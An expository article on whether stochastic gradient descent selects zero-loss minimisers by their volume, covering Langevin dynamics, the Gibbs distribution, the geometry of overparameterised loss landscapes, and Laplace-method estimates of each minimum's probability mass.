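# Does SGD select minimisers by their volume? The Gibbs distribution over neural network weights in high dimensions

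## Background: training noise, the Gibbs distribution and the many ways to fit the data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a few randomly chosen training examples, so the path of the weights is partly random. A large network can usually fit its training examples in infinitely many ways, and some predict new data better than others. One explanation of why SGD tends to end at good solutions comes from statistical physics. It treats the random part of each step as heat. The time a warm system spends near each solution depends heavily on how much volume surrounds that solution.

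### The loss and the noise in its gradient

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output. The weights w are the d numbers that training can change, so one setting of the weights is a point in a d-dimensional space. For n training examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i, the training loss L(w) measures the average misfit. Its squared-error version is

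L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i; w) − y_i)²,

which is zero exactly when the network reproduces every target. A global minimiser is a weight setting with the lowest possible loss, and for a network that can fit all its data this lowest value is zero.

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss in each of the d directions. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Plain gradient descent repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η sets the step size. SGD replaces ∇L(w) with the average gradient over a random batch of B examples. B is often around a hundred, while n is tens of thousands or more.

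The gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient, and it averages to zero over the choice of batch. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the usual approximation for its covariance as Σ(w)/B, where B is the batch size and Σ(w) is the covariance of the single-example gradients at w. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical size of the noise.

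### Why the solutions form a surface

Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations, f(x_i; w) = y_i, in d unknowns. A minimal example is the network f(x; w) = w1·w2·x, which has two weights, with a single training example whose input and target are both 1. The equation is then w1·w2 = 1, and its solutions form the two branches of a hyperbola, with points such as (1, 1), (2, ½), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). The solutions form a curve because there are two unknowns and only one equation. At each point, the loss stays at zero along the curve and rises in the direction perpendicular to it.

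The Hessian on this curve has eigenvalues 0 and w1² + w2². The curvature in the steep direction is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both points fit the example perfectly. A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, so every point on the hyperbola is degenerate.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the general version for networks built from smooth functions. Each equation typically defines a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space, and n such surfaces typically intersect in a set of dimension d − n, the zero-loss set Z0. The set has this dimension wherever the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the weights are linearly independent. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) states the same condition for this result.

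In exceptional cases, the zero-loss set has singular points. If the target in the toy example is 0 instead of 1, the solutions of w1·w2 = 0 form two crossing lines, and the gradient of the output vanishes where they cross. Changing the target to 0.001 removes the crossing. Sard's theorem, a classical result on smooth maps, guarantees that such a small change always works, because the targets that produce singular points have zero volume among all possible targets. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) uses the theorem to show that, for any fixed inputs, almost every choice of targets gives a zero-loss set without singular points.

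The codimension c of Z0 is the number of independent directions that lead out of it. It equals n with one output per example and bn with b outputs per example, as Cooper states in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020). Cooper also showed that, in the one-output case, the Hessian has exactly n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues where the n surfaces cross cleanly. In *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018), Zhang, Liao and colleagues count about a million weights and 60,000 equations for networks trained on CIFAR, a standard dataset of small labelled photographs. That leaves about 940,000 free dimensions. Requiring exact values for ten class outputs per image would still leave about 400,000.

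The theorem allows Z0 to be empty, so it does not prove that a solution exists. Cooper proves separately that solutions exist for feedforward networks with a suitable smooth activation and at least n units in the last hidden layer. Not every network has more weights than it needs to fit its data. According to *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025), many of today's large foundation models cannot memorise the vast data sets they train on. Such models do have spare weights when they are fine-tuned on a small data set.

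Every solution on the hyperbola computes the same function, f(x) = x, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions. Usually it does, as *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out for networks that fit their data exactly. For example, take the linear model f(x; w) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 and a single training example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. The model fits this example whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Its prediction on the new input (1, 0) is w1, which can be any number.

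### Langevin dynamics and its stationary distribution

Physicists have a cleaner model of noisy descent than SGD. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with Gaussian noise of equal, constant strength in every direction:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a short time Δt, each weight moves downhill by Δt times its slope and gets an independent random kick with variance 2TΔt, where T is the temperature.

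A single run never settles, because the kicks never stop. What can settle is the distribution over many independent runs. Write p(w, t) for the density of runs at w at time t. It obeys the Fokker-Planck equation, which Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems*, give in an equivalent form:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L + T∇p).

The first term in the bracket comes from the downhill drift and the second from the spreading effect of the noise. A stationary distribution is one for which the right-hand side is zero, so that further time changes nothing. The candidate is the Gibbs distribution (also called the Boltzmann distribution),

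p*(w) = exp(−L(w)/T) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw.

Differentiating the exponential gives

∇p* = −(1/T) p*∇L.

Multiplying by T gives

T∇p* = −p*∇L.

The two terms in the bracket then cancel:

p*∇L + T∇p* = 0.

The divergence of zero is zero, so ∂p*/∂t = 0 and the Gibbs distribution is stationary. Drift and spreading also balance at every point, so no net probability current flows anywhere, which is a slightly stronger result than stationarity.

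The cancellation requires noise that is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) and constant over the weight space. If the noise were stronger in some directions, a matrix would replace the single number T, and the two terms would no longer match. If its strength varied with w, the derivative would also act on the temperature and produce an extra term. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) proved that, in their model, the stationary distribution has the form exp(−L/T) if and only if the noise meets both conditions.

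Z must also be finite, since otherwise p* is not a probability distribution. The hyperbola example fails this condition. For a fixed w1, integrating exp(−L/T) over w2 gives √(2πT)/|w1|, and the integral of 1/|w1| over all w1 is infinite. The problem is general. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) treats an unbounded Z0 as a standard feature of networks with surplus weights. Theorists therefore either confine the weights to a bounded region or add a penalty on large weights (weight decay), so that the loss grows far from the origin. Both change the problem, and the resulting Gibbs distribution depends on the change made.

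According to Folena and colleagues, the Gibbs distribution is the only stationary distribution when the loss confines the weights and there are no disconnected regions. Any starting distribution then approaches it exponentially, though the rate may be extremely slow.

### Concentration and free energy

The Gibbs density is highest where the loss is lowest, but most of the probability can lie elsewhere. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in many dimensions the volumes can differ by far more than the densities.

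Concentration means that a small part of a space carries nearly all the probability. For example, if a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time is tossed a thousand times, the most likely single sequence is all heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur. More than 99 per cent of the probability belongs to sequences with between 870 and 930 heads, which make up less than one in 10^130 of all possible sequences. *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (2024) derives this concentration for long random sequences in general. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains that a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution also concentrates, with most of its mass in a thin shell away from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. For 10,000 independent Gaussian weights of variance 1, the distance from the centre is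 about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Free energy is the bookkeeping for this contest between density and volume. Take a region A of weight space with volume V_A and roughly constant loss L_A. Its Gibbs probability is proportional to

V_A · exp(−L_A/T) = exp(−(L_A − T log V_A)/T).

The quantity L_A − T log V_A is the free energy of the region, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Suppose T is 0.001 and one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another. The two regions are equally probable if the one with the higher loss has e^10, or about 22,000, times the volume. In 1,000 dimensions, it only needs to be about one per cent wider in each direction.

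The same trade-off applies to whole distributions. For a distribution p, the free energy is the average loss minus T times the entropy, F = U − TS, where the entropy S is larger when p is more spread out. F also equals T times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from p*, plus a constant. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the Gibbs distribution p* has the least free energy. At T = 0 only the loss matters. As T rises, entropy matters more, and the weights settle at a higher average loss.

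### Reading a temperature off SGD

SGD has no temperature setting, but we can assign it one through a rough comparison with Langevin dynamics. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, begin by noting that a batch gradient averages B random terms, so by the central limit theorem its noise should be roughly Gaussian if B is large enough. If we idealise the gradient of a single example as having variance σ² in every direction, everywhere in weight space, the batch noise has variance σ²/B in each direction. SGD multiplies this noise by the learning rate η, so each step includes a random displacement with variance η²σ²/B in each direction.

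One SGD step also moves the weights downhill by η times the gradient, exactly as Langevin dynamics does over a time Δt = η. In that time the Langevin kick has variance 2Tη. Setting the two variances equal, 2Tη = η²σ²/B, gives

T = ησ²/(2B).

With η = 0.1, B = 128 and σ² = 1, the temperature is about 0.0004, and doubling the batch size halves it. Chaudhari and Soatto have the same factor, η/(2B). Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, write ησ²/2, which is equivalent when σ² is the variance of the batch gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues' equilibrium formula gives a temperature four times as high as their own stochastic equation implies, apparently by mistake. If no example repeats within a batch, the temperature is also multiplied by 1 − B/n, which makes it zero when the batch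 is the whole training set, as expected.

This derivation is loose. If η shrinks while B stays fixed, T shrinks too, and the continuous limit is noiseless gradient descent. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) keeps T above zero by sending η and B to zero together at a fixed ratio, but a batch must contain at least one example. The formula is therefore best read as an approximation for small but finite steps.

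Its dependence on η/B has experimental support. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an image classifier, VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, and again with both numbers five times as large. The learning curves nearly coincided. But η and B enter the stochastic equation only through their ratio, whatever the form of Σ(w), so noise of any shape would give the same match. The experiment is therefore not evidence for isotropic noise or for a Gibbs distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes real gradient noise as neither isotropic nor constant.

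### Which solution does training reach?

All points of Z0 have the same loss, so the loss term cancels when we compare the free energies of regions around them. Volume then determines which region is more probable, at least for Langevin dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that SGD likewise ends in flat minima of large volume.

The starting point of training could also matter. Lavie and colleagues note that in linear regression, SGD that starts from zero weights reaches the solution with the smallest norm. For the model with w1 + w2 = 1, this is (½, ½), because every gradient is parallel to (1, 1) and the weights move only along that direction. The loss has the same shape around every point on the line of solutions, so the starting point alone determines which one SGD reaches. In a deep network, Z0 is curved and has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and the gradients change direction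 as the weights move. The question there is which global minimiser training reaches, and whether the volume around it affects the outcome.

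## The claim that SGD settles in large flat minima

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends at zero loss and, among the zero-loss minima, favours those with the most volume around them. This builds on two older ideas: that networks in flat minima predict new data well, and that the noise of small batches drives training towards such minima.

### Flat minima before the Gibbs argument

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Their longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997), measures the size of such a region with a box centred on one weight setting. The box extends along each weight axis as far as the network's outputs stay within a small tolerance. If the box is large, many of the weights can be specified with only a few digits. The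 number of bits needed to describe the weights is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the box volume. The principle of minimum description length then suggests that a network with a large box will overfit less.

This was a reason to want flat minima, and the paper gave an algorithm for finding them by adding a penalty that shrinks as the box grows. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested it on a noisy two-class problem where no method can get below 9.27 per cent error. Ten networks trained without the penalty ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten with the same starting weights and the penalty ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. So ordinary training didn't find the flattest minima, at least in these small networks, which had fewer weights than training examples.

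Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) made the link to noise in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding a tenth of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the small-batch networks were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate on test data. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a tiny box around the solution. By this measure the large-batch solutions were about 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

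Keskar and colleagues proposed that small-batch noise throws the weights out of narrow basins, while a wide basin can hold them. This explains escape from basins, but it doesn't give a long-run distribution or compare volumes. Their sharpness measure also depends on the direction in which the loss rises most, whereas volume depends on all directions. They found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions. Batch size may also affect accuracy for another reason. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed this effect to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch runs, and according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting that number removes the accuracy gap completely.

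### The argument

Zhang and colleagues replaced the escape story with an equilibrium one. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. SGD resembles Langevin dynamics. Each step is a full-gradient step plus gradient noise that is roughly Gaussian.
2. The long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics is the Gibbs distribution, so SGD's long-run distribution should be close to it.
3. If a degenerate and a non-degenerate minimum have the same loss, the Gibbs distribution favours the degenerate one, because the weights there can move some way in the zero-curvature directions at almost no cost.
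4. If two basins are equally deep, the one with the larger volume is more probable, and its advantage grows rapidly with dimension. A basin twice as wide in every direction has 2^d times the volume.
5. When a network has more weights than training examples, its zero-loss minima are degenerate and its other local minima generally aren't. SGD should therefore find global minimisers with high probability and, among them, the ones with the most volume.

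This argument is attractive because it barely depends on the temperature, which nobody knows very precisely for SGD. If the zero-loss minima have both the lowest loss and the largest volume, the Gibbs distribution gives them more probability than other minima at any temperature. The zero-loss minima all have the same loss, so their relative probabilities depend only on their volumes.

The claim that SGD prefers global minima to local ones depends on local minima having less volume. The separate claim that SGD prefers the flattest global minima is only about how zero-loss minima compare with each other, so it doesn't depend on the volume of local minima.

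### The case for degenerate global minima

The support for the claim about local minima is algebraic. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) sketches the argument under future work, and *Theory II* (Poggio and Liao, 2018) develops it.

Most networks of the time used the ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Poggio and Liao replace it with a polynomial of low degree. Every output of the network is then a polynomial in the weights, so fitting the data means solving n polynomial equations in d unknowns. Bezout's theorem bounds the number of solutions when there are as many equations as unknowns. If that number is finite, it is at most the product of the equations' degrees. Two distinct ellipses in a plane, for example, each have degree 2, so they cross in at most four points.

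With k layers and an activation of degree ℓ, each equation has degree about ℓ^k, so the bound on the number of solutions for n examples is ℓ^(kn). Poggio and Liao estimate that a problem the size of CIFAR-10 could have as many as 2^(10^5) solutions, even with only as many weights as examples. When there are about 10^6 weights and 6×10^4 equations, they expect a whole region of solutions in place of each isolated one, which makes the zero-loss minima highly degenerate.

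At a local minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero. This gives d equations in d unknowns, and such systems typically have isolated solutions. The zero-loss set also satisfies these equations, but it is a special case because each example's misfit is zero there. Poggio and Liao conclude that the other local minima are "generically" not degenerate.

The half about zero-loss minima is well supported. The algebra is about complex solutions, which can be far more plentiful than real ones. For example, w1² + w2² = 0 has two lines of complex solutions but only one real solution, (0, 0). Cooper's theorem avoids this problem for smooth activations, since it applies to real weights and almost all targets. The step from polynomials back to ReLU is less rigorous. Poggio and Liao call it qualitative, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have different numbers of zeros. They rely instead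 on experiments in which polynomial and ReLU networks performed similarly.

The part about local minima is much weaker. The d equations come from one network, and networks have symmetries that a typical system of equations lacks. In a ReLU network, for instance, one can double the weights into a hidden unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any output. A curve of constant loss therefore runs through nearly every local minimum. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, call this "trivial" degeneracy and note that it occurs even when there are far more examples than weights. So local minima of ReLU networks are usually degenerate as well, though they might still differ from global minima in the number of flat directions.

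ReLU networks can also have wide plateaus at positive loss. For f(x; w) = max(0, wx) and a single example whose input and target are both 1, every negative w gives output 0, loss ½ and zero gradient. *Loss landscape* (Poggio and Cooper, 2020) describes a general family of such points, where some examples fit exactly and the output for the others is stuck at zero, and classifies them as degenerate local minima. The analysis of these points needs exact ReLUs, while the theorem on global minima needs smooth activations. Poggio and Cooper call this mismatch "a possibly fatal weakness" in some of their arguments, though probably a technical one. They suspect that the remaining critical points form a set of lower dimension than the global minima, but leave the question to future work.

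The count of equations also fits the experiments less well than it fits the theory. In *Theory of Deep Learning II*, Liao and Poggio (2017) trained a network with 188,810 weights on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. That is nearly four weights per image, but the network has ten outputs, one for each class. Fitting exact values for all of them would take 500,000 equations, more than the number of weights. They also trained the network with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the right class but never reaches zero, so strictly speaking it has no zero-loss set. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that its valleys slope gently downwards to infinity.

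### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the resemblance to Langevin dynamics by plotting histograms of several gradient components late in training, when the training error was about 0.001. The histograms look roughly Gaussian, which supports using the central limit theorem for batches of moderate size. But they don't show that the noise is equally strong in every direction or the same throughout weight space, the two properties that matter most for the Gibbs distribution. Two components can both be Gaussian even if one is a thousand times noisier than the other, and the histograms come from only one point in training.

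They then ran Langevin dynamics in one to five dimensions on a hand-made loss with two equally deep wells, one twice as wide as the other in each dimension, and recorded how often the first weight was in each well. If the wells are exact scaled copies, the Gibbs distribution in d dimensions gives the wider one 2^d times the probability of the narrower one. Its share should rise from 67 per cent in one dimension to 80, 89, 94 and 97 per cent in two to five. The histograms show this kind of shift. Similar runs with a degenerate and a non-degenerate minimum favoured the degenerate one. These runs illustrate the Gibbs distribution well, but the answer was known in advance and they don't involve a neural network.

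One of these tests included SGD, on a loss with two weights, and SGD also preferred the degenerate minimum. But SGD's noise depends on how the loss is divided among separate examples, so the same two-weight surface can give very different noise. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the division they used.

The experiment closest to practice compared ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10 with SGD plus Gaussian noise. In Poggio and Liao's version of the plot, the added noise has three strengths, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The error curves are similar, with slightly better validation results for the noisy version. One would expect this result if SGD's own noise were already like Langevin noise, but also if the added noise were too weak to matter. Comparing SGD with full-batch descent plus added noise would have been more informative.

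To measure flatness in a real network, Zhang and colleagues moved the weights away from a minimum in a random direction until the loss had changed by 0.05. The flatness radius is the average distance moved. They measured it for networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Weights moved | MNIST, true labels | MNIST, random labels | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10, random labels |
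|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.4 ± 2.7 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 17.0 ± 2.4 | 5.7 ± 1.0 |
| Top layer only | 15.0 ± 1.7 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 19.5 ± 4.0 | 12.1 ± 2.6 |

The differences are large, and they fit the idea that networks that learn a real pattern sit in wider regions. But training on random labels changes the loss function and its minima, while the selection claim is about the many minima of one loss. Testing that claim requires comparing the minima that SGD reaches with others that fit the same data, as later sampling experiments try to do.

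The radius is also an imperfect stand-in for volume. In a basin that is roughly quadratic, with Hessian H, a random direction has an average curvature of tr(H)/d, where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. The loss rises by ε at a distance of about

r = √(2εd / tr(H)).

The radius thus measures the Hessian trace, while the volume depends on the product of the curvatures. Curvatures of 1 and 1 have the same sum as 1.99 and 0.01, but the second pair encloses about seven times the area. The radius can also change while the function the network computes stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to argue that most notions of flatness cannot be applied directly to explain generalisation.

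Liao and Poggio provide the most direct evidence about local minima. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, and met no bad local minima. With a small enough learning rate and enough time, they always reached zero classification error on the training data. If gradient descent can do this without noise, a preference for volume isn't needed to explain why SGD can too. SGD's solution did generalise better, with a test error of 32 per cent against about 40 per cent for full-batch descent. Noise may explain the difference, but so may the number of updates, because with batches of 100 SGD makes 500 updates in each pass through the data and full-batch descent makes one.

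### What is proved and what is assumed

Zhang and colleagues call their claim a conjecture and aim for "the level of formal rigor of a physicist". The part they consider straightforward concerns SGDL, a modified algorithm that adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to each SGD step. Even SGDL doesn't quite give a Gibbs distribution, because SGD's own noise is still present. The added noise would have to be much stronger than SGD's for the combined noise to be roughly equal in every direction.

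They also point out that SGD's noise scales with the learning rate η, where a discretised Langevin equation would have √η. This is why the temperature ησ²/(2B) is proportional to η. The learning rate in their version of SGD decreases over time, so the temperature falls during training. The Gibbs distribution therefore changes throughout training, and the distribution of the weights may or may not stay close to it.

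The argument rests on two further assumptions, one about the loss and one about the weight space. Zhang and colleagues assume that deeper minima have broader basins, and use this to prove that SGDL concentrates on the minima most robust to changes in the weights. They regard the assumption as satisfied when all the minima being compared have zero loss, which is fair, since equally deep minima can't violate it. The assumption isn't automatically satisfied when global minima are compared with local ones, and there it rests on the doubtful half of the Bezout argument.

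They also put the weights on a torus, where a weight that leaves one end of its range comes back at the other. This keeps the total volume finite, so the Gibbs distribution exists. Their simulations barely changed, because the weights mostly stayed within bounds anyway. This suggests that the torus has little effect on SGD over the length of a training run, but the Gibbs distribution covers the whole torus, including distant parts of the zero-loss set that no run visits.

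### The turn to minimum norm and margin

The group quickly changed its view of what the argument explains. *Musings on Deep Learning* (2017), an earlier memo, claimed that SGD selects solutions with "maximum generalization". The later memo by Zhang and colleagues presents its argument as explaining optimisation rather than generalisation. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues turned to the size of the weights to explain generalisation.

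They argue that near a zero-loss minimum, a deep network behaves like linear regression with surplus weights, with a loss that is roughly quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest. As in the linear case, a run that starts with small weights should then end near the minimum-norm solution. For classification, they connect a small norm with a large margin, meaning that the training examples lie far from the boundary between classes. They also say that the earlier phrase "isotropically flat" is "strictly wrong" for a polynomial loss, because a polynomial that is constant throughout a small neighbourhood is constant everywhere.

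Selecting minimisers by norm and selecting them by volume can give different results. In the linear model whose solutions satisfy w1 + w2 = 1, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, (½, ½), while the Gibbs distribution spreads evenly along the whole line of solutions, within whatever bounds one sets.

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two quite well, although that was not its purpose. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 passes through the data. Then, every 100 passes, they added Gaussian noise to all the weights, with a standard deviation a quarter of that of the weights in each layer. After each perturbation the training loss returned to its earlier level, but the norm of the weights grew and the test loss kept rising. Random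 perturbations followed by descent are a crude form of Langevin dynamics, and here they moved the network along the flat directions to worse solutions. This shows that equal noise in every direction is not enough to improve a solution, but it doesn't refute the volume argument, because the perturbations were large and the run was nowhere near equilibrium.

By 2020 the comparison with Langevin dynamics was in doubt. Poggio and Cooper warn that the analogy between SGD and gradient descent plus noise can be "quite misleading". They observe that at a global minimiser every example has zero misfit, so every batch has zero gradient and SGD stops. At most other critical points the gradients of the examples cancel only when summed, so a batch of one still moves the weights. This favours global minima for a reason unrelated to volume, though weights that keep moving can still stay inside the same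 basin. It also means that the noise depends on the weights.

The group has nevertheless continued to teach the volume argument. The lecture slides in Poggio Lab's *Deep Learning Theory* (2024) present it as intuition, and add a "tiny amount" of white noise to SGD to make the Langevin equation technically correct. They label as a conjecture the claim that other critical points are less degenerate. Much of the rest of the lecture is about other effects of training, including margins and how small batches combined with weight decay push weight matrices towards low rank.

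## How much probability each minimum receives

The Gibbs distribution divides its probability among equally deep minima in proportion to their mass, which is the integral

M = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw

over a region around each minimum. (If the minima differ in depth, the loss at the bottom matters as well.) The volume argument needs M to vary enormously from one minimum to another. In high dimensions it often does, but by how much depends on the kind of minima one compares, and part of the effect cancels between two zero-loss solutions.

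### Wells of the same shape

If one of two separate wells is a copy of the other stretched by a factor a in every direction, the wider well receives a^d times as much probability, whatever the temperature and the shape of the wells. Substituting w = a·u in the integral for the wider well gives the integral for the narrower one times a^d, because each of the d coordinates contributes a factor a.

With a = 2 and d = 5 the ratio is 32, which gives the 97 per cent in the five-dimensional simulation by Zhang and colleagues. With d = 100 it is about 10^30. At the size of a real network, even a tiny difference in width is decisive. A well that is one per cent wider in each of a million directions has about 10^4321 times the mass, and one that is seven parts in a million wider has about a thousand times the mass.

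The ratio of 10^4321 depends on one well being wider in every direction. The logarithm of the mass ratio is a sum of d terms, one for each direction, and the terms can have either sign. If one well is wider by one per cent in some directions and narrower by one per cent in others, independently and at random, the sum typically has size 0.01·√d. For a million directions that is 10, which gives a ratio of about e^10, or 22,000. This is still a strong preference, though far weaker than before. Nobody knows whether the differences in width between two minima in a real network are consistent across directions or mostly cancel.

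### Quadratic minima

Near an isolated minimum w* whose Hessian H has only positive eigenvalues, the loss is roughly ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). Along the eigenvectors of H the integral splits into d Gaussian integrals, and a direction with curvature h contributes √(2πT/h). Multiplying them gives

M = (2πT)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2),

where det(H) is the product of the curvatures. This is Laplace's method. Stretching a well by a divides every curvature by a², so the formula reproduces the factor a^d.

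The Gibbs distribution therefore gives more mass to minima that are flatter as measured by the determinant of the Hessian. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue can rank minima in the opposite order. In 100 dimensions, let minimum A have one curvature of 100 and 99 curvatures of 1, and let minimum B have 100 curvatures of 1.2. A has the larger trace (199 against 120) and the larger top eigenvalue (100 against 1.2). Yet det(H) is 100 for A and about 8×10^7 for B, so A has about 900 times the mass. B is the flatter minimum by both the flatness radius of Zhang and colleagues, which follows the trace, and the sharpness of Keskar and colleagues, which follows the steepest direction.

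The temperature cancels when one compares two quadratic minima, so cooling does not sharpen the preference. Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, studied the limit T → 0. For several wells, as Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, reports the result, the limiting probability of well i is

det(H_i)^(−1/2) / Σ_j det(H_j)^(−1/2).

A sharp minimum keeps its share of the probability however low the temperature gets, but the shares do not become equal. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) derives the same weights and notes that the shares are equal only if the determinants are equal.

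Laplace's method is exact in the limit T → 0 at fixed d, but it can fail badly for networks, where T is small but fixed and d is very large. *A geometric Laplace method* (Léger and Vialard, 2022) gives the first correction, which is proportional to T and depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. For the one-dimensional loss w²/2 + w⁴/4, it multiplies the mass by about 1 − ¾T, or 0.9997 at T = 0.0004. If the loss is a sum of a million such terms, the factors multiply to about e^(−300), or 10^(−130). At realistic temperatures, then, the determinant is reliable for comparing two minima only if the loss is very close to quadratic or the minima differ only in curvature, with higher derivatives similar enough for the corrections to cancel.

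### Minima flatter than a quadratic

The loss can rise along a direction that has zero curvature at the minimum. For L = w⁴ the mass is about 1.81·T^(1/4), while for L = w² it is about 1.77·T^(1/2). The quartic minimum therefore receives about 10 times as much probability as the quadratic one at T = 10^(−4) and about 100 times as much at T = 10^(−8), so lowering T strengthens the preference in this case.

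Athreya and Hwang proved a general version of this in 2010, and Bras states the theorem in full. It uses exponents α_1, …, α_d at each minimum, chosen so that rescaling weight j by T^(α_j) turns L/T into a fixed function g as T → 0. A quadratic direction has exponent 1/2, a quartic one 1/4 and a sixth-power one 1/6. The mass near the minimum then scales as T to the power Σα_j. In the limit, the minima with the smallest sum share all the probability, in proportion to ∫ exp(−g). A minimum with one very flat direction can still receive none. For example, if a loss behaves like w1² + w2⁸ near one minimum and like w1⁴ + w2⁴ near another, the second receives all the probability, because its exponents add up to 1/2 and those of the first add up to 5/8.

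Finding the exponents is the hard part. Bras gives an algorithm that first separates the directions with positive second derivative, then looks at fourth derivatives in the remaining directions, and so on. Terms that mix these groups can remain in g. In Bras's example w1² + w2⁴ + w1w2², the mixed term remains because it shrinks at the same rate as the other two. Completing the square shows that it adds 7 per cent to the mass and does not change the exponents. The algorithm works up to order 8, but from order 10 on it needs an extra assumption about the mixed terms.

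These theorems still cover only isolated minima, where the loss eventually rises in every direction, so they don't apply to networks with surplus weights, whose solutions form continuous surfaces.

### A smooth zero-loss set

By Cooper's theorem, the zero-loss set Z0 is typically a smooth surface of codimension c. Weights near it have the form w = u + v, where u is a point on the surface and v is a displacement in the c perpendicular directions. The loss is about ½vᵀH⊥(u)v, where H⊥(u) is the c × c part of the Hessian in those directions and has only positive eigenvalues.

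At low temperature v has size of order √T. Over so short a distance the bending of the surface hardly affects volumes, so the volume element is close to an element of surface area times dv. Integrating over v leaves the mass per unit area at u:

(2πT)^(c/2) det(H⊥(u))^(−1/2).

The first factor is the same everywhere on the surface, so it cancels in normalisation and the limiting density along Z0 is proportional to det(H⊥)^(−1/2). Masiha, Shen and colleagues prove this in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) for minimisers that form a bounded, connected surface without edges, under conditions that include quadratic growth of the loss far from the surface. For a network, the result applies only if weight decay or a box confines the weights, and only to Langevin noise. Wojtowytsch shows that noise that vanishes on Z0 gives a different density.

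On the toy network's hyperbola w1·w2 = 1, H⊥ is the single number w1² + w2², so the density per unit length is proportional to 1/√(w1² + w2²). The density is about seven times as high at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), but a region of high density can still hold little mass. In terms of w1, the mass element is proportional to dw1/|w1|, so the stretch from w1 = 1 to 10 holds as much mass as the stretch from 10 to 100. If each weight is limited to an absolute value of at most 100, only 15 per cent of the positive branch's mass lies between w1 = ½ and 2, the region around its flattest point.

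When a real network reaches zero loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ/n, where J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues of H⊥ are the nonzero eigenvalues of this Hessian, which are also those of the n × n matrix JJᵀ/n. The density is therefore high where the outputs on the training examples change little when the weights change, or where several of them change in nearly the same way. In a linear model J is constant, so the Gibbs distribution spreads evenly over the solutions.

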